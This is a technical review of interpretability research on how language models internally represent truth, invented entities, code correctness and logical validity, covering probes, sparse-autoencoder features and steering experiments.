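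*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) labels both the Staakess statement and its negation, "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate", as "neither", because the labels are meant to reflect what a model has learned, not what exists. It defines a statement as neither true nor false for a model if the model's training gives too little support both to the statement and to its negation. One could instead argue that the Staakess statement is false because there is no such city, in which case its negation should be true.

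They studied 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and built three datasets, in which about half the statements contain "not".

| Dataset | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Mâcon is located in France." | "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador." | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." |
| Medicines | "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors." | "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina." | "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." |
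| Words | "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay." | "Towner is not a type of a resident." | "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging." |

The researchers generated the names with a program that chains letters together according to how often they follow one another in real names. They then removed any names that turned out to exist. Of 500 generated city names, 219 remained after they checked a geographical database and searched the web.

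### Three assumptions about truth probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions they find in earlier work, including the assumption that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis. A single axis leaves no separate place for a statement like the one about Staakess.

They also doubt that a dataset's labels match what the model knows. We can look up Bissau on a map, but a model that never learned about it has no more reason to reject the statement about Bissau than the one about Staakess.

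Finally, they criticize the practice of reading truth from the final token. In an example with Llama-3-8B, a mean-difference probe correctly classified a false statement at its full stop. The text continued after that, and at its closing question mark the same probe gave a score of 0.95, which means true. The probe also gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence contained a claim.

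### How the three-way probe works

Their own probe, sAwMIL, looks at every token and sorts statements into three classes. It works as follows for the Staakess statement.

1. The training labels apply to whole statements, so the method has to work out which tokens matter. For the classifier that detects "neither", the Staakess statement is a positive example and all true and false statements are negative ones. A support vector machine, which looks for the weights that separate two classes by the widest margin, tries to score every token in a negative statement at −1 or below. In a positive statement with L tokens, it only needs an average of at least (2 − L)/L. This is the average when one token scores +1 and the rest score −1. If the model cuts the Staakess statement into 12 tokens, the average has to reach −0.83.
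2. The method then relabels the tokens of the positive statements. A token stays positive only if it has one of the highest scores and belongs to the part that completes the claim. The tokens of "Marbate" can therefore stay positive, but those of "The city of Staakess is located in" all become negative.
3. A second support vector machine learns from the individual tokens with their new labels.
4. The researchers build two more classifiers in the same way, one for true against the rest and one for false against the rest. A formula turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1, for example 0.05 for true, 0.10 for false and 0.85 for neither.
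5. The last step, conformal prediction, decides whether the probe should commit itself. It gives each label an oddness score, (1 − (p − q))/2, where p is the label's probability and q is the highest probability among the other labels. In the example this is 0.125 for neither, 0.875 for false and 0.9 for true. A label survives if more than about a tenth of the statements in a held-out set were at least as odd under their correct labels. If exactly one label survives, the probe gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains.

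When new statements resemble the held-out ones, the surviving labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average.

### Where binary probes put Staakess

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added conformal prediction to three binary truth probes, which let each probe label a statement "neither" when its score fitted neither true nor false statements, or fitted both. The probes rarely gave invented statements this label. The table shows how the mean-difference probe, applied to the last token, classified the invented city statements in six models.

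| Model | Called true | Called false | Called neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, base | 4% | 79% | 16% |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 34% | 55% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, chat | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, base | 21% | 48% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, chat | 38% | 59% | 3% |

Another binary probe, TTPD, fits one direction for truth and another for whether the statement contains "not". It classified nearly all statements about invented cities as false in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, but 98% of them as true in the chat version. A probe fitted only on true and false statements can give any score to a third kind of text, as in the Denver example.

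The three-way probe did much better. The table shows its Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect classification, 0 for guessing), averaged over the 16 models.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

These scores don't show that sAwMIL is a better method than a binary probe, because sAwMIL, unlike the binary probes, was trained on labelled examples of invented statements. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary support vector machine trained on all three classes at the last token, which did about as well as sAwMIL on last tokens but transferred less well to other topics. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from adding the third class.

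The result still shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the three kinds of statement. The models used this information poorly when the researchers asked them directly. The chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B scored 0.35 on the word statements when it had to choose an answer from a list, but the probe scored 0.93 on the same model's activations.

### Whether true and false are opposites

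Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. They base this on the angle between two directions, one that separates true statements from the rest and one that separates false statements from the rest. They summarize the angle as an effective rank, which is 1 if the two directions lie on a single line and 2 if they are at right angles and equally long. The effective rank averaged 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the ordinary support vector machine.

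Under the usual formula, two equally long directions that are partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.5, give a value of 1.93. A value of 1.93 therefore doesn't establish that two directions are nearly independent.

The way the classifiers divide the data could also produce this value. As a toy example, suppose the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average invented one at (0, 1.73). True and false statements then differ along a single axis. But each classifier has to separate its own class from both of the others, and the difference vectors reflect this:

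- true against the rest: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, −0.87)
- false against the rest: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 0.87) = (−1.5, −0.87)

The two vectors have a cosine of −0.5 and an effective rank of 1.93. If the invented statements were at (0, 0), halfway between true and false, the vectors would be (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which are exact opposites with an effective rank of 1.

The finding is therefore good evidence that invented statements lie off the line between true and false ones, and so that "not true" is more than one state. It is much weaker evidence that truth and falsehood themselves need two axes. Both of sAwMIL's classifiers also learn to reject early tokens such as "The city of", which gives their directions something else in common. This may be why sAwMIL has a higher effective rank than the ordinary support vector machine, whose training data didn't include those tokens.

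### Steering with the truth directions

To test whether models use these directions, the researchers cut off each statement just before its answer, as in "The city of Riga is located in". They moved the last activation forwards or backwards along a probe's direction and recorded how the log probability of the correct answer changed. They also recorded the change for a random answer of equal length, because moving the activation in almost any direction changes many probabilities.

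Suppose the forward push raises the correct answer's log probability by 0.5 and the backward push lowers it by 0.3, while the same pushes raise and lower the random answer's by 0.1 each. The total change is 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.2 for the random one, so the effect specific to the correct answer is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Dividing the absolute value of this effect by the spread that remains in the data after fitting makes effects comparable across models.

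| Direction | Pooled effect | Significant cases out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, true against the rest | 0.439 | 41 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 40 |
| Support vector machine, true against the rest | 0.334 | 34 |
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 24 |

sAwMIL's direction had almost three times the effect of the mean-difference one. But TTPD nearly matched it after training on true and false statements alone, so a direction doesn't need a third class to affect the model's output. The researchers steered only with directions for truth. Whether the "neither" direction affects what a model writes is unknown.

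### A missing truth value or an unfamiliar name

All the "neither" statements contain invented names, and none of the others do. The third signal could therefore indicate that the model has no support for the claim or its negation, or just that the names are unfamiliar.

Models have a signal for unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 2 models to compare names the model could recall facts about with names it couldn't. They found a feature that responds to unknown players, films, cities and songs, including "Wilson Brown" as a basketball player and the film "20 Angry Men". When they strengthened this feature in the chat version of the smaller model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refused one about a well-known player. The prompts were questions or unfinished sentences,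 so the feature doesn't depend on a claim being true, false or neither.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) followed up on the three-way probe in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They measured how familiar the names in each kind of statement are by averaging the probability that a model gives to the names' tokens. They also added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The table shows their results for Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model.

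| Dataset | True | False | Fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.248 | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.021 |
| Medicines | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.064 | 0.034 |
| Words | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

True and false statements are almost equally familiar, so familiarity can't explain how a probe separates them. But it could easily explain how the probe separates invented statements from both true and false ones. Good transfer between topics doesn't count against this explanation, since the invented names are unfamiliar in every topic.

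An illustration by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also favours the unfamiliar-name reading, though it covers one sentence in one model. Their classifier for "neither" didn't respond to a sentence that makes no factual claim, although a general detector of missing truth values should have.

The relabelling step trains sAwMIL to ignore everything before the answer. We therefore learn little about the model from the fact that sAwMIL responds only at the end of the statement and not at "Staakess", where a detector of unfamiliar names would respond. A better test would use familiar words in a claim that nobody can settle, such as "The number of trees in Denver is odd". This statement should trigger the third signal if that signal marks missing support, but not if it marks unfamiliar names.

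Later work has built on the first reading without such a test. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) apply the three-way probe to 12 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and interpret "neither" as suspended belief. People can suspend belief about familiar things, such as whether it will rain next week, and tests that use invented names can't show whether the signal covers such cases.

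### Fiction as a middle case

Fictional statements could help separate the two readings because they use more familiar names for things that don't exist. Dies, Maynard and colleagues used them for a different purpose. For 21 models, they relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, refitted the probe, and counted how many actually true statements it stopped accepting.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
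|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Fictional | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Random activations | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The figures are shares of all the true test statements, added up across the models. Invented statements were more disruptive than random numbers only on the words dataset, where the difference was tiny. Whether invented or fictional statements were more disruptive also varied by dataset. The researchers found a larger difference between the two when they put 100 invented or fictional statements at the start of a prompt. Models then withdrew a median of 51% of their correct judgements about cities after invented statements and 27% after fictional ones. This result concerns how prompts influence answers and doesn't show where fictional statements lie in relation to true, false and invented ones.

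The label "neither" is debatable for fiction. Ying and colleagues count "Peter Pan can fly" as true and its negation as false, and treat fictional truth as one of several kinds of truth. A statement about Bikini Bottom might have both a truth signal of this kind and a signal that its subject isn't real, but a probe that assigns only one of three labels can't show both.

None of these datasets includes nonsensical statements made from familiar words, such as "The city of Riga is located in yesterday". Testing them would show whether the signal for invented names also responds to the mismatches of meaning that Lepori and colleagues studied.

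### Invented words and misspellings

An invented word looks much like a misspelling. "Candigemia", from the medicines dataset, is one letter away from candidemia, a real blood infection. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad removed invented cities and drugs if a web search found a real one that differed by only one or two letters, but they don't describe the same rule for diseases. They checked the invented dictionary words only against word lists, which would not catch words that are a letter or two away from real ones.

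Ferrando and colleagues found that their feature for unknown names also responded to "Michael Joordan", so a misspelled famous name can activate the same feature as an unknown name. If the third signal depends on that feature, a true statement with a misspelled name might be grouped with the "neither" statements.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test ill-formed text. Their templates produce some awkward phrases, such as "a type of a resident", but these occur in true, false and invented statements alike. The study therefore shows that a model can represent false statements differently from statements about invented things when both are well-formed. It gives no evidence about whether ungrammatical text produces the same signal as invented statements, produces a signal of its own or leaves the signals for true and false unchanged.

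Running the three-way probe on ungrammatical sentences wouldn't settle this. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so it could only signal a fourth state by abstaining, and it also abstains on ordinary statements when its classification is uncertain. Researchers would need to add ungrammatical statements as a fourth class and compare its direction with the other three. A useful test set would contain versions of one fact: "The city of Denver is in the United States", the same sentence with "are" instead of "is", with Denver misspelled as "Denvver", and with the invented name "Staakess" in place of Denver.

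## Code that breaks the language's rules compared with code that gives the wrong result

Code allows a cleaner comparison than English, because a computer can check both whether a program is well-formed and whether it gives the right result. The function below should return the largest number in a list.

| Version | Code | Result for the list 3, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `def largest(xs): return max(xs)` | 7 |
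| Does not parse | `def largest(xs): return max(xs` | A syntax error before anything runs |
| Crashes | `def largest(xs): return max(len(xs))` | A type error, because `max` needs several numbers and `len(xs)` is just one |
| Wrong value | `def largest(xs): return min(xs)` | 3 |

The second and third versions fail no matter what the function is meant to do. The last version is wrong only because it doesn't match its task, and it would be correct if the function were named `smallest`. A model can therefore detect the missing bracket from the code alone, but it has to compare the code with a task to represent the last version as incorrect.

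### A feature for errors in code

The best-known early evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of the chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the roughly one million features in their smallest autoencoder responded to errors in code.

The first test was a short Python function for adding two numbers, with one variable name misspelled as "rihgt". The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onward. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to typos in English prose. It detected more than typos in code, because it also responded to division by zero and to function calls with invalid input.

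"Rihgt" causes an error because no variable has that name. Unlike a misspelled English word, it would have been valid if the programmer had spelled it that way throughout the function. The researchers don't report testing a function with a consistent misspelling, which would show whether odd spelling contributes to the feature's response.

Python accepts the misspelled name and crashes when it reaches that name, whereas C rejects it before the program starts. The feature responded in both languages, so it seems to depend on the type of mistake rather than when the language catches it. The researchers discuss no examples of functions that run normally but return the wrong value. They don't claim the feature covers every error, and they suspect many other features represent other kinds.

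Changing the feature's value also changed what Claude wrote. When the researchers set it to a high value on code without a bug, Claude produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on code with a bug, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. In one case Claude also rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

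Hardy and Padó later looked for this kind of feature in English grammar and almost never found one. One possible reason is that error messages often follow faulty code in the training text, so a model that represents the error can predict the message. An ungrammatical English sentence rarely has such a clear effect on the text that follows it. But the comparison is loose, because Templeton and colleagues chose one striking feature in a much larger model and did not measure how reliably it detects errors.

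To notice a wrong result, a model also needs to represent what a function computes. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude that represents one such computation, addition. It was active on the name of a function that adds numbers, even if the function adds them by calling another function, but not on the name of a function that multiplies. Forcing the feature on made Claude treat other code as if it performed addition.

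### Choosing the correct program

Later studies looked for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their problems came from two Python benchmarks: HumanEval, which has short self-contained tasks, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call on external software libraries. They found the direction as follows:

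1. They gave the model a task followed by a correct program, then the same task followed by an incorrect one, and recorded the last token's activation at every layer.
2. They subtracted one activation from the other, and then subtracted the average difference across all tasks.
3. They took the direction along which the results varied most, and chose its sign so that correct programs usually scored higher.
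4. They selected the layer that worked best on a separate set of tasks.

They tested the direction by using it to score four programs for each new task, one correct and three incorrect, and choosing the program with the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For comparison, they also chose programs by the average log probability of their tokens and by the model's stated confidence, elicited in two ways. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each method chose the correct program. It includes only the better form of stated confidence, and the direction was fitted on the same benchmark.

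| Model | BigCodeBench: probability | BigCodeBench: stated confidence | BigCodeBench: direction | HumanEval: probability | HumanEval: stated confidence | HumanEval: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 |
| CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 |
| OpenCoder | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

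The direction did best in every row. The researchers conclude that the models represent correctness internally, but leave open whether that representation reflects the logic of the code or surface patterns that tend to accompany correct code.

The probability scores on BigCodeBench are a reason to suspect surface patterns, because their 5% accuracy is far worse than guessing. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three incorrect ones were always attempts by other language models, to which the models evidently assigned higher probability. A direction that recognized reference solutions by their style could therefore answer every question correctly without representing correctness.

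A second experiment in the same study happens to remove this difference in origin. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the study used the direction to rank them. The table shows how often the top-ranked program passed the tests on BigCodeBench. The synthetic data consists of 20 tasks for which a single language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect program.

| Model | Random choice | Direction fitted on BigCodeBench | Direction fitted on synthetic tasks |
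|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeLlama | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenCoder | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

The BigCodeBench direction did worse than random choice in all four models, while the synthetic one did better in three. We would expect this if the BigCodeBench direction mostly detected style. The evidence is weak, however, because few of the programs were correct and most of the gaps amount to only a handful of the 367 tasks. On HumanEval, the direction fitted on that benchmark did much better than random choice in Qwen (85.1% against 64.5%) but much worse than random choice in OpenCoder (63.6% against 76.9%).

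### Programs that differ by one fault

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these results depend on the method, using 576 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt, token position, fitting data and way of computing the direction.

The only consistent improvement came from using the plain difference vector instead of the earlier method, which used the direction of greatest variation. If the earlier method always subtracted in the same order, its second step removed the average difference that a difference vector keeps, which may be why it did worse.

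The best choice of tokens depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a difference vector identified the correct program for 71–77% of tasks when the researchers averaged activations over the whole response, but only 48–54% when they used the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65–75% compared with 50–64% for the average.

Accuracy also depended on which problems the researchers used to fit the direction. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy fell from 52% to 35% when they used beginners' problems from another benchmark, and to 22%, about chance, when they used the synthetic tasks. On HumanEval, the same two changes lowered it less, from 50% to 43% and 42% respectively.

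The researchers then built pairs of programs that differ by a single fault. A script made one small change to a correct solution, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and kept the altered version (a mutant) if it failed the benchmark's tests. Every mutant was still valid Python, and a type check blocked changes that would obviously make the program crash, such as subtracting one piece of text from another.

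A direction fitted on these pairs also identified the correct program in pairs from new tasks, 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. None of the mutants contains a syntax error, so the activations must carry some information about other kinds of faults. Style is also a poor explanation, because each mutant is nearly identical to the correct program.

To test whether the direction depended on surface form, the researchers had another model rewrite the mutants, for example by renaming variables, and kept only rewrites that failed in the same way as the originals. Adding these hardly changed the results, which were 81.7% on BigCodeBench and 71.1% on HumanEval. Both studies by Ribeiro and colleagues used only Python, so they don't show whether the direction applies to other languages.

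It is less clear that the direction represents wrong results in particular. The most common change on BigCodeBench, at about 31%, was deleting a statement, which can crash the program by leaving a variable undefined. The pairs therefore probably mix crashes with wrong values. The direction might also be detecting unlikely code, since mutants may contain code that programmers seldom write, such as `if True:`. The researchers did not test this by comparing the direction with string probability on these pairs.

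The direction fitted on mutants did not help much with the original task of choosing among four programs. On BigCodeBench it was right 19.6% of the time, below chance, compared with 56.7% for a direction fitted on the benchmark's own pairs. On HumanEval the gap was small (47.6% against 52.8%). Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy is a different property from judging independent attempts. Another possible explanation for the BigCodeBench result is that the direction fitted on the benchmark's own pairs detects the style of reference solutions.

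### Predicting failure before the code exists

Some studies use activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-4B could predict from these activations whether the model's solution would be correct. The probe did far better than predictions based on prompt length, and it lost little accuracy when the effect of length was removed.

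Such a signal can't represent a missing bracket or a wrong operator, because neither exists yet. It more likely reflects how hard the task is for the model, and it could be useful as a warning.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, also used activations from the end of the prompt. They studied Gemma-2-2B on about 1,000 basic Python problems and chose sparse autoencoder features in two ways. To predict whether the model would solve a problem, they chose the features whose strength differed most between problems it went on to solve and problems it failed. To steer the model, they chose features that were active on many more problems of one kind than the other.

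The feature that they report as a reliable predictor of failure did almost the same as predicting failure every time. Its F1 score was 0.821. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted failures that are real) with recall (the share of real failures that are predicted), and 1 is perfect. The model failed 70.1% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The feature's precision was 0.703 and its recall was 0.985. Its AUC of about 0.6 suggests that how strongly the feature activates carries a little more information than its yes-or-no predictions.

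The feature for predicting success had an F1 of only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent incorrect code as an anomaly but have no corresponding representation of correctness. However, always predicting success would give an F1 of 0.46, so this feature beat its trivial baseline, unlike the feature for predicting failure. The gap between the two features' scores mostly reflects how often the model fails.

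Steering the model by strengthening the feature associated with success fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's usual success rate, that means fixing about 28 programs in every 1,000 and breaking about 44. One fix corrected a wrong value in a function that should have counted the characters in a text. The original had returned zero for each of them, and the steered version counted them properly.

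When the researchers removed this feature's direction from the model's weights, 83.6% of the previously correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% after removing an unrelated direction. Without this feature's direction, the model often wrote only comments or nothing. It therefore seems to need the direction to write code at all, which makes the failures weaker evidence that the direction represents correctness.

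### Bugs in Java

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) compared finished Java functions that contained bugs with their corrected versions. They used 488 real bugs from Defects4J, 90 from GitBug-Java and 162 artificial ones from a Java version of HumanEval. One buggy function put a slash at the end of a database address even when no database name followed. It runs, but it can return a malformed address.

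Researchers passed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B through sparse autoencoders and kept the features that differed most between buggy and corrected functions. They then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on those features. The best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on HumanEval. Half the functions were buggy, so labelling every function as buggy would also give an F1 of 0.67. The highest score comes from the smallest dataset, where a fifth of the data is only about 36 functions.

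Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, such as which tokens occur, since other researchers have found seemingly interpretable features even in models with random weights. One of the two features they illustrate comes from the first layer of Gemma, where the model has done little of the computation needed to determine what a function does. They also suggest that labelling bugs by kind would make a better test than giving them all the same label.

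### What a failed test can mean

The code-error feature in Claude came from an autoencoder trained without labels, and the Java study labelled functions as buggy or corrected. All the other studies described so far take their labels from tests. A program that fails any test counts as incorrect, whether it doesn't parse, crashes or returns the wrong value, so the labels don't separate these kinds of failure. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) notes a similar problem in studies of programming errors, which often group distinct failures in interpreted languages such as Python together as runtime errors.

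What such a probe learns therefore depends on which failures are common in its data. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Huynh and Lin, 2025) surveys two analyses with very different figures. In an analysis of seven models, including GPT-4, syntax errors made up less than 10% of all errors, even though missing library imports were counted as syntax errors. In the other, which included several older and weaker models, missing or badly structured blocks of code accounted for 40%.

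More recent results also vary by model and language. In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026), the main cause of failure was incorrect syntax for the small Qwen3-4B (40%) and incorrect logic for Qwen3-Coder-Next (70%). *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on deliberately obscure programming languages. In the better-known ones, 15–20% of attempts had compile errors and 35–60% had logic errors. In the rarest, 70–100% of attempts failed before they could run.

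For capable models writing Python, a probe trained on test results should mostly learn about wrong results, although rare failures can still strongly influence a difference vector. Suppose that syntax errors and wrong values move activations in perpendicular directions. If 10% of failures are syntax errors and both faults move activations equally far, the difference vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the wrong-value direction and only 0.11 with the syntax direction. But if a syntax error moves activations nine times as far as a wrong value, the cosine is 0.71 with each.

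### Separate labels

Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, came closest to separating these failures. They gave each program one label for whether it ran and another for whether it passed its tests, and trained separate classifiers to predict them. (A third classifier predicted whether the code was secure.)

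Earlier work used a fixed position. For example, *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) used only the last token at the last layer. Because the best position differed between models, Vu and colleagues instead took activations from several layers at the first and last tokens of the response and of the code, and trained their classifier to give more weight to the most informative ones. Their method was up to 19% better than other approaches at predicting whether complex code would run, and up to 111% better at predicting whether it would pass its tests.

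Their counts also show how much the meaning of a failed test can vary. A program that doesn't run can't pass its tests, so the share of failures in which the program didn't run is the number that didn't run divided by the number that failed.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP (basic problems) | DevEval (code for existing projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 23% | 18% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 18% | 8% | 70% |
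| Code Llama 7B | 16% | 31% | 73% |
| Code Llama 13B | 26% | 28% | 59% |
| Code Gemma 7B | 35% | 31% | 74% |
| Magicoder 7B | 15% | 8% | 75% |

A probe using DevEval's test results would be trained mostly on programs that don't run, while one using HumanEval's would be trained mostly on programs that run but fail the tests. The two probes could easily learn different directions even though both are labeled "correctness".

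These labels still don't isolate broken syntax. Vu and colleagues define the first property as compiling without errors, but they labelled a program by whether the Python interpreter ran it successfully, so a missing bracket and a crash get the same label. Type errors are a large enough group to study separately. According to *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), forcing models to follow a language's type rules as they generate code reduced compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP.

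Whether a program crashes or gives a wrong value can depend on the input. *PyMETA* (2026), which tests whether models can diagnose students' programs, includes a program that prints "e" instead of "1" for one input and crashes on a shorter input. The dataset labels the program as a crash, but four models that saw only the first input called it a logic error. More generally, the models predicted logic errors too often, sometimes for code with syntax errors that would stop it from running. These results come from the models' answers to prompts, so their activations might still have distinguished the errors.

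No published study seems to have compared the directions for parse errors, type errors and wrong outputs. So we don't know whether a probe for wrong results would also flag a missing bracket, or whether the code-error feature in Claude would respond to `min` where the task needs `max`. Researchers could start from the same correct programs, fit a separate vector for each type of fault, and test each vector on the other faults. Separating labels this way is practical, since *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) already does something similar by leaving security failures out of its correctness label.

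Changing the task while keeping the code the same would make the comparison sharper.

| Code | Task: return the largest number | Task: return the smallest number |
|---|---|---|
| `return max(xs)` | Correct | Incorrect |
| `return min(xs)` | Incorrect | Correct |
| `return max(xs` | Ill-formed | Ill-formed |

A direction that represents correctness should reverse its ranking of the first two programs when the task changes. A direction that only detects odd or improbable code should keep the same ranking if it ignores the task. A direction for broken syntax should separate the third program from the first under both tasks.

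## Invalid arguments compared with false conclusions

An invalid argument breaks a rule of inference, so it is ill-formed whether its conclusion is true or false. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) illustrates the four combinations of validity and truth with syllogisms, which are arguments about three categories with two premises and a conclusion.

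| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

Both valid arguments have the form "All A are B. All A are C. So some C are B." If at least one A exists, it is both a B and a C, so the conclusion follows whatever the letters stand for. The invalid argument with a true conclusion has a form that doesn't guarantee its conclusion. Replacing canines with horses keeps both premises true but changes the conclusion to "Some dogs are horses", which is false.

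A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, such as "All canines are cats". A model that rejects such an argument could therefore be reacting to the false premise, the false conclusion or both.

### How plausibility biases verdicts

People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same tendency in language models. Content had little effect on simple inferences but a strong effect on syllogisms, in both models and people. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of 14 more recent models still did better when the logical answer was also the intuitive one.

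Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this bias in ten chat models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premise types. Each combination appears with ten sets of nouns, and each set has both a true and a false conclusion. About 42% of the syllogisms are valid. The researchers call a syllogism plausible if its conclusion is true in the real world. The models had to answer "valid" or "invalid", either directly or after reasoning step by step (chain of thought).

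If A is the model's accuracy on one of the four groups, the content effect is

CE = ½ [A(valid, true) − A(valid, false) + A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true)].

The first difference is how much a true conclusion helps with valid arguments, and the second is how much a false conclusion helps with invalid ones. The effect is 1 if plausibility alone determines the verdict and 0 if plausibility makes no difference on average.

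| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 97.7 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 97.5 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Average of the four | 81.6 | 94.6 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
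| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.017 |

For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the two differences are 100.0 − 60.9 = 39.1 points and 98.0 − 67.5 = 30.5 points, which average 34.8 points, or 0.348. Qwen3-14B's bias is more one-sided. It rarely accepts an invalid argument because the conclusion is true, but it rejects 39% of valid arguments with false conclusions.

Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with chain of thought. Small differences between these figures mean little. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this problem, warns that small samples may not distinguish a content effect from noise. A model can also have a low content effect despite reasoning poorly, since one that always answers "invalid" has an effect of zero.

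### Vectors for validity and truth

To find out why plausibility affects these verdicts, Bertolazzi and colleagues built two difference vectors at every layer from activations at the last token before the verdict. The validity vector points from arguments the model called invalid to those it called valid. The plausibility vector points from statements the model called false to those it called true in a separate task, where it judged single statements such as "All evergreens are pines". For both vectors, they grouped the examples by the model's own verdicts instead of the correct answers.

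They then tried to reverse each verdict by adding the vector when the model was about to answer negatively and subtracting it when the model was about to answer positively. In late layers, each vector reversed nearly all the verdicts in its own task, while in early layers it reversed almost none.

In the layers where both vectors worked well, their cosine similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. As controls, the researchers built one vector for whether a request is harmless or harmful, and another for whether a word names a broader or narrower category than another word. The cosine similarities between these control vectors and the validity vector were between −0.17 and 0.13.

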